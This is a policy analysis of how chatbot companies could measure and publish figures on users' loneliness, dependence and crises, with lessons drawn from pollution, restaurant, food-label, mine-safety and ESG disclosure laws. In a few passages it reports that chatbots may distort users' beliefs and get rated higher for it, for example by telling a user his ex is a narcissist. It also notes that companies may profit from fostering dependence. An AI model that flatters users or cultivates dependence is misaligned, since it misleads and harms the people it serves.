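To detect this kind of harm, a company has to ask users how they are. Loneliness is the easiest place to start, because psychologists have measured it with standard questionnaires for decades, both in people who use chatbots and in people who don't. A large company could easily afford to survey about 1,600 users each quarter, which would give it an 80% chance of detecting a change as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found.

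Dependence is harder to measure because people don't agree on what it means. Under the People-First bill, a user is dependent once a chatbot becomes one of their main sources of comfort or company. OpenAI looks for attachment that comes at the expense of other things. Anthropic separates attachment from reliance and reserves the most serious rating for people who can't function. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening and still sees his daughter every weekend could be dependent under the bill, outside OpenAI's definition, and moderately attached on Anthropic's scale.

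Researchers often adapt dependence questionnaires from scales for addiction or for relationships between people, and an item such as "I feel anxious when I can't use it" may mean something different when it refers to a tool. An office worker who can't finish a report without ChatGPT and a teenager who can't fall asleep without talking to a chatbot character might give the same answer. Before regulators use a scale to compare products, someone should check whether high scorers on each product go on to lose sleep, friends or jobs at similar rates.

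A low loneliness score can also hide dependence. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of companion chatbot users, called "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. Reporting separate averages for loneliness and problematic use would only partly reveal this group, because the same averages could occur if the less lonely users and the problematic users were different people. The company would also have to report how many users had both low loneliness and high problematic use.

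Asking users whether they liked a conversation is not an adequate substitute for measuring their wellbeing. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. A chatbot might therefore get a higher satisfaction score by telling a user that his ex is definitely a narcissist.

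People don't reliably report even their own habits. Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues ended, people in the two-week group reported using AI much less than the other participants reported. Among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in actual use was small and not statistically significant. Fewer people shared records than answered the survey, which may explain part of the mismatch between reported and recorded use. Still, a company that has logs should use them to measure behaviour and survey people only about how they feel.

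Survey results also depend on who responds. Suppose 20% of a chatbot's users are lonely and the company invites 100,000 users to take a survey. If 15% of lonely users respond and only 9% of the others do, the company will report that 29% are lonely. If the response rate among lonely users then falls to 12%, perhaps because the invitation moved from the chat window to an email, the reported figure drops to 25%. A rule could require companies to keep the same method and publish the response rate, but this would only reduce the problem.

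Surveys of current users also leave out everyone who quit. About a quarter of the people Zhang and colleagues reached at follow-up had stopped using Character.AI. Some may have left because it was making them miserable, and others because they no longer needed it. If a company surveyed only current users, its figures could improve simply because its unhappiest users had left. Following a fixed group of people, including those who leave, would give a fairer result. Ideally, an independent firm would run the survey, so that users who see the chatbot as a friend don't feel they are grading it.

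An improvement in users' wellbeing wouldn't prove that the chatbot helped. People often download a companion chatbot at a low point, such as after a breakup, and most would feel better three months later anyway. A company could truthfully report that new users became less lonely even if its chatbot had no effect.

### What companies could publish now

The available measures are good enough for some uses and not for others:

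| Indicator | Ready to publish? | Good use | Bad use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent tests of how each chatbot treats simulated users | Yes | Comparing products | Estimating how many users come to harm |
| Share of users showing signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania | Yes, for large chatbots, after clinicians check a sample | Following one company over time and planning crisis services | Ranking products or blaming them for the distress |
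| Loneliness, from a standard questionnaire | Yes, with response rates | Following one product's users over time | Ranking products with different kinds of users |
| Dependence, from classifiers or questionnaires | Not yet as a public score | Helping regulators and researchers find a definition that predicts harm | Scores in an app store |
| Effects of randomised product changes on users' wellbeing | Yes, for changes tested on enough users | Finding features that harm or help people | Measuring the total effect of using a chatbot |

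Tests of model behaviour are the best choice for parents who want to compare chatbots today. An outside body could run the same scenarios on every chatbot and keep some of the scenarios secret.

A regulator could require companies to publish crisis figures with the definition used, the period covered, the total number of users, the share of flagged cases that clinicians confirmed, the margin of error and, after any change of classifier, the results from both the old and new versions. These additions would have made OpenAI's 2025 estimates far more useful, and most of them take only modest work for a company of that size.

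Public health agencies could use such figures without knowing what caused the crises. If a state knew that 0.12% of its ChatGPT users showed confirmed signs of suicidal planning each week, it could judge whether its helplines had enough capacity for ChatGPT to refer all of them.

The most valuable figures may come from randomised product experiments, which Minnesota already requires social media platforms to describe. A chatbot company could assign users to different versions at random, then ask each group about loneliness and sleep a month later. Any difference between the groups couldn't then be explained by lonely people being more drawn to chatbots. With 1,600 respondents in each group, the company could usually detect an effect as small as 0.1 standard deviations.

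Dependence indicators need a trial period. For a year or two, companies could confidentially give a regulator several indicators, including how many users say they have lost sleep or stopped seeing friends because of the chatbot. Researchers could then follow up with volunteers to find out which indicators predict that people will be worse off later. If none does, regulators would have good reason not to publish a dependence score and could limit specific features instead.

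## Whether figures aimed at the public change what companies do

Even an accurate figure helps users only if it leads the company to treat them better. The first reports under US chatbot laws aren't due until 2027, so the best evidence comes from older disclosure laws on factory pollution, restaurant hygiene and food.

### Factory pollution

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, partly in response to the 1984 chemical plant disaster in Bhopal, India, according to The Regulatory Review's *When does requiring companies to reveal their pollution affect their behavior?*. Factories that use or make more than a threshold amount of a listed chemical must report how much of it they release each year, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures. The inventory itself doesn't limit releases.

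Releases reported to the US Toxics Release Inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and early research suggested that investors were part of the reason. Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out in June 1989, and that journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. Konar and Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industry.

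In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui (2005) points out a statistical weakness in the share-price evidence. Every company's figures came out on the same day, so any other news that moved oil or chemical shares that morning would have affected many companies at once. A hundred companies then provide much less evidence than a hundred separate events. If their unexplained returns had a correlation of 0.1, the true margin of error would be about 3.3 times what it would be if they were independent. After correcting for this, Bui found no significant drop in oil companies' shares. That result doesn't show what happened to the shares of chemical manufacturers, which reported the most pollution.

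Bui also looked at why oil refineries became cleaner. Refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, such as sulphur oxides, also released fewer toxic chemicals, so much of the improvement seems to have been a by-product of conventional regulation. Refineries were also cleaner in states with their own targets for toxic releases. Bui concludes that disclosure probably helped, most likely because state and local governments used the data to regulate more strictly.

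Public pressure may have mattered too. *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment* (Cohen, 2001) cites a study that found larger cuts in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, though those states may also have had tougher regulators. The evidence on whether neighbours noticed the figures is mixed. Bui and a co-author found no effect on house prices in Massachusetts, but Sanders found that prices fell by 2% to 3% where newly listed industries began reporting.

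It's also unclear how much pollution really fell, because factories report their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops didn't always match what was in the air. They also found that the numbers reported for lead and nitric acid didn't follow Benford's law, a pattern in many naturally occurring sets of numbers where about 30% start with a 1 and under 5% start with a 9. This suggests that factories weren't estimating those releases accurately. But accuracy can improve, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

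Reporting thresholds cause another problem, because a factory that drops just below one can stop reporting while still polluting. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that this could explain up to 40% of the decline in reported pollution in Massachusetts.

More recent declines are also hard to interpret. The EPA (2025) reports that releases to air fell by 32% between 2014 and 2023, and attributes the drop mainly to electric utilities, which released less hydrochloric and sulphuric acid. But utilities that burn only natural gas don't have to report, so one that closes its last coal plant disappears from the inventory. Its releases may really have fallen, but the reason could be the price of gas rather than the published figures.

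Publishing data doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. ProPublica reporters found figures on the EPA's website that appeared to show dangerous emissions but had caused no public outcry. When the reporters investigated, they found that the figures were wrong.

Researchers can't directly test whether the inventory reduced pollution, because nobody tracked toxic releases before it began. A chatbot law could avoid this problem by having companies send figures to a regulator for a year before publishing any. It could also stagger publication across companies, so that researchers could compare those whose figures are public with those whose figures aren't yet.

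### Restaurant grades

Los Angeles County did have earlier data, because its inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their results, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Restaurants earned an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for a score in the 80s, and a C for one in the 70s.

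The best-known study of the grades is Jin and Leslie's *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Once restaurants had to display their grades, revenue rose by 5.7% at those with an A (nearly $15,000 a year on average), rose by 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by about 5%, after allowing for changes in how inspectors calculated them.

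Higher scores don't necessarily mean cleaner kitchens, because inspectors may have become more generous once a bad grade could cost a restaurant money. The Transparency Policy Project reports some evidence that inspectors became more lenient over time. To address this concern, Jin and Leslie used hospital records and found that admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20% in Los Angeles compared with the rest of California. They concluded that hygiene had really improved.

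The hospital finding hasn't held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added reports of illnesses that doctors and laboratories must send to health departments. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. Its main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Cases then fell across the region, including in Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants:

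| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Los Angeles | Salmonella cases per 100,000 people, Orange County |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998, when Los Angeles introduced grades | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made the end of the outbreak look like an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues showed this by rerunning the original analysis as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found about the same "effect", although none of those counties had changed its policy.

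When they compared Los Angeles with those counties instead and corrected a flaw in the original model, the effect disappeared. But the margin of error was wide, so the grades could have reduced admissions by a tenth or had no effect.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, accept that the decline in Los Angeles wasn't significantly different from the decline in the rest of Southern California, but suggest that the grades may have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, find this implausible, and their own explanation fits the data much better. The decline began in 1994, and the region covers more than 55,000 square miles. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants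 in Los Angeles, so any benefit should have appeared there first and spread gradually.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result still stands, and *Digitizing Disclosure* supports the idea that customers respond to hygiene information. It found that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on Yelp, the restaurant review site, reduced people's intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%. The rise in inspection scores is harder to interpret without the hospital result, since it could partly reflect lenient inspectors. Other cities may have had more success. A study described in Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) linked the city's grades to fewer salmonella cases.

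The illness finding had been influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades after Jin and Leslie published it, and officials or commentators cited it in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. It also shaped the wider argument about disclosure. Fung, Graham and Weil treated the grades as a model for other laws, and even Ben-Shahar and Schneider accepted them as a success.

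Customers can respond to a published chatbot score, and the score can improve, without clear evidence that anyone is better off. A regulator that publishes a score for how chatbots treat teenagers should therefore also survey teenagers independently, starting before the first scores come out.

### Food labels

Food labels provide the clearest evidence that companies can change a product even when consumers barely respond. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2018) combined 60 studies from 11 countries. Some measured what people bought or ate, and others what manufacturers put in their products.

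| What changed | Average effect of labels | 95% range | Study results combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Vegetables people ate | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

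Food labels didn't significantly change how much sodium people consumed, but manufacturers still reduced the amount in their products, according to World Obesity's summary, *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors*.

The evidence on manufacturers is limited, though, with only four results for sodium and three for trans fat. Health campaigns and, in some places, bans also targeted trans fat, so labels may not be the only cause of its decline.

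A company can have good reason to respond to a small number of customers. Suppose a biscuit maker earns $20 million a year, and 2% of its customers would switch brands over the trans fat listed on the label. It would lose $400,000 a year. If changing the recipe costs $300,000 a year, the company should change it, and the 98% of customers who never read the label will get the healthier biscuit too.

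Public figures may work less well for chatbots than for other products, because a chatbot can treat each user differently. A company could make its chatbot less clingy for new users, who might be put off by a bad figure, and leave it unchanged for users who are already attached. People who ignore the figure would then not benefit from others reading it. A law could prevent this by requiring companies to report results separately for new and long-standing users.

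### Whether chatbots meet the same conditions

Four conditions recur in these cases, although none of the cases proves that all four are necessary.

| Condition | Factory pollution | Restaurant grades | Food labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple measure | Partly: pounds released are easy to read but say little about danger | Yes: one letter | Partly: shoppers have to know which numbers matter |
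| Comparable companies | Mostly within one industry | Yes | Mostly within one type of food |
| Audience able to switch or protest | Neighbours can rarely move, but they can put pressure on officials | Diners can eat elsewhere | Shoppers can choose another brand |
| Company able to fix the problem | Often, but it can be expensive | Usually, and some violations take little time to correct | Often, by changing the recipe |

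The simplicity of a food label matters a great deal. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, which reviewed 156 studies, found that warnings about unhealthy nutrients raised the odds of choosing a healthier product about 3.6-fold, compared with 1.5-fold for traffic-light labels. A chatbot's app store page could similarly warn parents that the chatbot failed an independent test of how it treats children. A figure for suicidal planning looks just as simple, but parents could easily misread it as the share of users whom the chatbot had made suicidal.

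The information also has to be recent. Cohen notes that the EPA took up to 18 months to publish pollution data. A chatbot company might replace its model several times in that period, so parents would be reading about a model that was no longer in use.

Environmental managers told Cohen that they closely watched their competitors' figures to see how their own company ranked. Managers at chatbot companies might do the same, which could lead to improvements even if no user ever saw the numbers. But the rankings have to be accurate, and Bennear found that analysts who ignored the effects of reporting thresholds could place up to 45% of factories in the wrong quartile.

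Chatbots are even harder to rank by their users' wellbeing, because they attract different kinds of people. It would be fairer to compare a chatbot's figures with its own past figures, or to compare two companion chatbots whose users are similar in age.

Published wellbeing figures may influence companies if users can switch or protest. Switching chatbots is harder than switching restaurants, because a rival's chatbot won't have the user's past conversations about her divorce or her mother's illness. Letting users take their chat history and character settings with them would make switching easier, but it could also help them carry a harmful attachment to the next app.

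Zhang and colleagues found that many people leave companion chatbots. However, the most attached users are probably the least likely to leave because of a published figure, so the figure could look worse even as the number of dependent users falls.

Suppose a chatbot has ten million users, of whom 5% are dependent. After it publishes this rate, 20% of the other users leave, but only 2% of the dependent ones do. Assume too that 40% of dependent users pay for a subscription, compared with 5% of the rest:

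| | Before publication | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent users | 500,000 | 490,000 |
| Other users | 9.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Dependence rate | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| Subscribers | 675,000 | 576,000 |
| Share of subscribers who are dependent | 30% | 34% |

The company has lost 15% of its subscribers, so it has a strong reason to act. But dependent users now provide a larger share of its income, which could tempt it to cater to them instead of winning back the people who left. Regulators should therefore publish the number of dependent users, the percentage of users who are dependent, and how many dependent and other users left.

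People who aren't attached to a chatbot, such as parents, teachers and journalists, can still apply pressure. Campa (2012), in *Press and Leaks*, found that factories with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. If Bui is right about how the pollution figures worked, officials may be the most important readers of chatbot figures too.

Chatbot companies can address some problems by changing their products, often quickly, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's replies on emotional reliance. They can also stop late-night notifications or keep their chatbots from making users feel guilty for leaving. They have far less control over whether users are lonely, because that also depends on users' families, jobs and health.

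Publishing wellbeing figures is most likely to work on failures that are cheap to fix, such as a missed crisis referral. It is less likely to change features that keep people paying, unless regulators are prepared to restrict those features when the figures don't improve. Los Angeles restaurants that earned an A for hygiene made more money, but a companion chatbot company that encourages users to log off and see their friends might lose some of its best customers, so it will encourage this willingly only if a bad figure would cost it more than losing them.

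## What ESG reporting shows about figures aimed at investors

Investors could penalize a company financially for a bad wellbeing figure even if no users leave. Governments have tried using investor pressure to address other problems through ESG reporting, in which companies report on environmental, social and governance matters, mainly for investors.

Suppose a mining company reports a poor safety record. Investors may expect fines and stoppages, and so pay less for its shares. The company then raises less money when it issues new shares, and managers who own shares lose money. Large shareholders can also press managers in meetings or vote against directors. Even if investors do nothing, managers may improve safety because they can see how the company ranks against its rivals.

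### Safety records in mine owners' financial reports

The best evidence on investors comes from US mines. The Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law passed in 2010, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already public elsewhere, so the law added almost no new information and only put the records where investors would see them.

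Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners weren't registered with the SEC. Safety citations and injuries fell at the mines covered by the law, relative to the others. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, reports that in the working paper, which covered 151 registered owners, citations per inspection hour fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%. Mines report their own injuries and could hide some, but government inspectors issue the citations, so hidden injuries probably don't explain the whole result.

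The law followed an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 people in April 2010. The comparison removes any effect the disaster had on all mines equally, but it can't rule out that the disaster alarmed large listed companies more than small private ones.

Investors seem to have noticed the reports. An early version of the study, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their value when they disclosed an imminent danger order, which inspectors issue when a hazard could soon kill or seriously injure someone. For a company worth $5 billion, that is about $20 million. Some of the loss may reflect coal that miners couldn't dig during the order. But Christensen and colleagues also looked at mutual funds' holdings and concluded that greater awareness of safety problems was a likely explanation for the improvement.

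The safety gains came with lower labour productivity at the affected mines. A chatbot company that made its product do less to keep users talking would probably see a similar drop in its engagement figures.

The mining result suggests that states could strengthen their chatbot laws at little expense by requiring listed companies to repeat their crisis referral numbers in their annual reports. California will post this data on a state website, but few investors are likely to visit it. However, a referral count is much more ambiguous than a safety citation, so investors might punish a company for getting better at spotting people in crisis. Chatbots also have no equivalent of the mine inspector, who produces a record that the company doesn't control. And a rule for listed companies wouldn't cover any companion chatbot company that stayed private, just as the mining rule didn't cover the mines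 in the comparison group.

### Carbon emissions in UK annual reports

Since 2013, UK-incorporated companies listed on a stock exchange have had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues explain that power plants, steel mills and other sites in the EU's carbon market were already reporting their emissions to a public register. An investor could have looked up each of a company's sites and added the numbers, but the new law required the company to do it.

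The register gave researchers data from before the law, which they never had for the Toxics Release Inventory. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in UK companies' emissions with that of similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The UK companies cut theirs by about 8% more.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Downar and colleagues' 2020 draft estimated a fall of 14% to 18%, depending on the specification, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated about 16% for the same law. The published version of Downar and colleagues' paper found a fall only about half as large. The two versions also differ on how the cuts affected firms' finances. The draft found that production costs rose by an average of 9%, almost offset by higher sales,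 whereas the published version found no significant harm to profit margins.

According to *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, the UK law covers a company's own emissions and those from the energy it buys, but not its suppliers' emissions. Lawmakers drafting a chatbot law would face a similar choice. If OpenAI had to report only on ChatGPT's users, its figures would leave out a lonely person talking to a companion app that runs on an OpenAI model.

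### How the UK's pay gap narrowed

The UK's pay gap law shows that a published figure can improve in a way few of the law's supporters intended. Since 2018, employers with at least 250 staff have had to publish the mean and median gap between men's and women's pay on their own websites and on a government portal. The law covers both private and listed companies, so employees, job applicants and journalists can apply pressure as well as investors.

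Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024) compared employers above and below the 250-employee threshold, before and after the law. They found that the law closed 19% of the pay gap by slowing the growth of men's pay. In its summary of the research, the American Economic Association stresses that the law didn't raise women's salaries.

Suppose that without the law, men at a company would have earned £20 an hour and women £17. Closing 19% of the £3 gap by lowering men's pay leaves men on £19.43 and women still on £17. The women earn no more than they would have without the law, and their employer has a smaller wage bill, though someone who objects to unequal pay as such could still call this a success.

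Blundell and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that employers under more public scrutiny narrowed their gaps the most, which supports the idea that publication itself matters. But the comparison is most informative about employers near the threshold, and a bank with 50,000 staff might respond differently from a firm with 260.

A wellbeing metric could go wrong in the same way if it measured a gap between groups. If companies had to report how much lonelier their heavy users are than their light users, a company could narrow the gap without helping any heavy user, by drawing light users into longer conversations until they became lonelier too. The law would need to make companies report each group's loneliness separately.

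### Why ESG raters disagree

Few investors read hundreds of company reports, so many rely on agencies that turn the reports and other data into ESG ratings. These agencies often disagree about the same company. The business school MIT Sloan reports an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies' ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, two agencies with that correlation would rank a random pair of companies in opposite orders about 29% of the time, compared with 50% if they rated companies at random.

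Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, used data from six agencies to work out where the disagreement comes from. The examples below apply their categories to chatbots.

| Source of disagreement | Share of the total | What it would look like for chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement: agencies use different indicators for the same thing | 56% | Both agencies rate dependence, but one uses hours of use and the other a questionnaire |
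| Scope: agencies rate different things | 38% | One agency counts loneliness and the other ignores it |
| Weight: agencies disagree about how much each thing matters | 6% | Both agencies use the same loneliness score, but one gives it twice the importance |

ESG rating agencies disagree mostly because they measure the same quality differently. Differences in values seem to explain little of the disagreement, judging by the weights agencies give each category. Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which an agency's overall view of a company influences its scores in specific categories. An analyst who admires an AI company's safety research might judge its treatment of lonely users too kindly.

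When ESG rating agencies disagree, managers have only weak reasons to improve. If a chatbot company spends $5 million helping users sleep and one agency raises its rating while another lowers it, the finance director will probably question the spending.

Berg (2025) points out that credit ratings predict a single outcome, whether a borrower repays. ESG ratings have no comparable outcome to predict, so their disagreements can last indefinitely. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) still oppose requiring every agency to use one official method, because it would entrench an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. They also find that the existing ratings contain some useful signal despite the noise. Berg instead favours standardising the data that companies disclose. For chatbots, regulators could define how to count users in crisis and leave investors to argue about how much the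 number should matter.

Carbon emissions are unusually easy to standardise. Burning a litre of diesel releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide whoever burns it, so an accountant can estimate a lorry fleet's emissions from its fuel bills. Other greenhouse gases can be converted into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide, so a company can report one total. Nobody has a comparable way to combine different harms to users' wellbeing, such as a teenager losing sleep and a widower no longer calling his daughter.

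Some social measures do work, such as mine injuries and hourly pay. Regulators could define these precisely enough for researchers to detect a change. But companies already had accident logs and payrolls, whereas a chatbot company would have to create much of its evidence on wellbeing, with the measurement errors that classifiers and surveys bring.

### Governments have narrowed ESG reporting

The broadest ESG mandates have not lasted well. In March 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that would have required listed companies to report on climate risks and many larger ones to report their emissions. Opponents sued, and the SEC paused the rule a month later, before any company had to comply. In March 2025, under new leadership, it stopped defending the rule in court.

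In 2022 the EU passed a much wider law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which would eventually have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025 EU lawmakers agreed to limit it to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in yearly turnover, which excludes most of the original group. Supporters of the cut argued that the paperwork was making European companies less competitive.

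Most companies hadn't yet published any reports before this retreat, so it doesn't show that the reports had no effect. It does suggest that a mandate needs to be cheap enough to comply with that it can survive a change of government. The UK pay gap law requires a handful of numbers that an employer can calculate from its payroll, while the original EU standards contained more than 1,000 possible data points.

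Those EU standards still come closer than US securities law to requiring wellbeing metrics. They follow a principle called double materiality, under which a company has to report a serious effect on people even if it doesn't affect profits. One of the standards, adopted in 2023, deals with consumers and end-users, including their health and the protection of children. However, it mostly covers policies, actions and targets, and prescribes no measure of how users are doing.

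### What Anthropic tells its investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its prospectus gives an early look at what a chatbot company tells investors. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document. SpaceX's prospectus had 38 pages of them out of more than 250. Anthropic warns, for example, that its models could develop faster than its safety measures, leading to incidents that damage its reputation and business.

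A long list of risks doesn't measure harm, because companies have a legal reason to include every risk they can think of. Shareholders find it harder to sue over a danger that the prospectus mentioned. Chakravorti, who runs a register of AI risks and so has an interest in the comparison, found that Anthropic's filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and doesn't mention the loss of skills. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wants to sound like a normal business.

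The financial figures are far more exact. Anthropic had $17.0 billion in revenue and a $567 million operating loss in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). As a listed company, it must update such figures every three months. US securities rules don't require a similar figure for the wellbeing of Claude's users.

Anthropic has a duty that most listed companies lack because it is a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that promise to serve the public as well as shareholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and with its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Those people would seem to include users who become dependent on Claude.

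Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but lets the board choose the standards for measuring progress. Experts quoted in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) say the company has wide leeway over how to measure that progress. Chakravorti argues that its disclosures so far describe effort rather than results.

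Anthropic promises to publish its *Public Benefit Report* (2026) annually and names human flourishing as part of one of its five goals. In the foreword, its president, Daniela Amodei, describes asking 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and quotes a worker in Colombia who could cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Such stories are encouraging, but investors can't learn from them how many people now spend less time with their families.

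A better source, Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), came out two weeks after the shares began trading. It studied about 2,000 Claude users and found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI, such as how intentionally they used it, than to how much they used Claude. These are associations, so they can't show that using Claude differently would make anyone happier. Still, they give investors a reason not to treat hours of use as a measure of benefit or harm.

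Anthropic published the study voluntarily and can decide whether to repeat it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that a stock market listing should bring out much more information, because investors will ask questions and the company will want their trust. That information may include wellbeing data, but only if investors ask about it.

Shareholders would struggle to make the company publish dependence indicators. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a special share, so such a proposal couldn't pass without their support. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the directors and could press for these figures. But Gadinis says the trust can't make everyday decisions for the directors or management, and might not be able to remove a majority of the board.

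### Investors' requests for wellbeing data

Investors have asked technology companies for something similar before. In January 2018 the investment firm JANA Partners and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, wrote to Apple about children's phone use. They asked the company to support research on the effects of that use and to give parents more control. Five months later Apple announced Screen Time, a tool for monitoring and limiting use. This was a product feature rather than a published figure, and the letter may deserve only part of the credit, because Apple had said that new features were already on the way.

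Since 2023, some Meta shareholders have proposed that the company set targets and publish yearly metrics on whether it is reducing harm to children on its platforms. The proposals failed, largely because Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls most of the votes. Meta now offers AI chatbots on the same platforms, so a similar proposal could easily include them.

Investors requesting figures from a chatbot company would also need to specify what to measure. Anthropic has set up a $5 million programme to fund independent, open-source tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing, and acknowledges that the industry is still working out clear standards for how models should behave in emotional conversations. Until there are agreed measures, investors who ask several companies about user dependence may get answers they can't compare.

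### When investors would want more dependence

Under US law, information is material to investors if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For investors who care only about returns, user wellbeing is material only when it affects the company's profits.

How much user wellbeing matters to investors therefore varies between companies. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* attributes Anthropic's growth mostly to corporate customers and reports a forecast that 5.4% of US internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. A scandal over lonely users would probably threaten a larger share of OpenAI's revenue than of Anthropic's, and it could threaten all the revenue of a company that sells only AI companions.

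Dependence can also make a company a lot of money. Suppose a companion chatbot gains a million subscribers a year at $10 a month. Dependent users stay for 24 months and pay $240, while the others stay for six months and pay $60. If 20% of subscribers become dependent, the company eventually earns $96 million from that year's subscribers. If it redesigns the chatbot so that only 10% become dependent, it earns $78 million.

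The redesign spares 100,000 people from dependence and costs the company $18 million in revenue, or $180 per person. Investors will favour it only if each dependent user costs the company more than that in expected lawsuits, fines and lost goodwill:

| Expected legal and other costs per dependent user | Costs avoided by the redesign | Revenue lost | Net effect on the company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
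| $50 | $5 million | $18 million | −$13 million |
| $180 | $18 million | $18 million | 0 |
| $400 | $40 million | $18 million | +$22 million |

Publishing a dependence indicator could raise these costs by giving lawyers and regulators new evidence. It could also raise the share price, because an investor comparing a chatbot with 5% dependence to one with 15% might think the second has more loyal customers.

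A subscriber who chats for five hours a day pays the same $10 as one who chats for five minutes, but uses far more computing power. Suppose a dependent user costs $6 a month to serve and any other user costs $1. The company then makes $96 from each dependent user and $54 from each of the others, so preventing a case of dependence costs it only $42 in profit. Expected legal costs of $50, which were far too low to justify the redesign before counting computing costs, would now justify it.

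Companies that charge by the message or sell advertising don't have this reason to discourage heavy use, because each extra hour brings in more money. Their investors are the most likely to welcome a high dependence figure. Regulators who rely on investor pressure should therefore find out how a company makes money before they assume the pressure will help users.

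## What the EU's Digital Services Act has produced so far

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online services to assess the risks they pose to society, and lets the European Commission fine them if the assessment or the response is inadequate. Enforcement therefore doesn't rely on users or investors to punish a company for a bad figure. Social media companies have completed three rounds of these assessments, which show what companies write when a law requires them to cover users' wellbeing without specifying how to measure it.

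### From designation to publication

The Act's strictest rules apply to services that have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large online platforms or search engines. The law firm Slaughter and May counts 28 designated services. Companion apps will usually be too small to qualify. MiniMax, for example, had 27.6 million monthly users, which would be below the threshold even if all of them lived in the EU.

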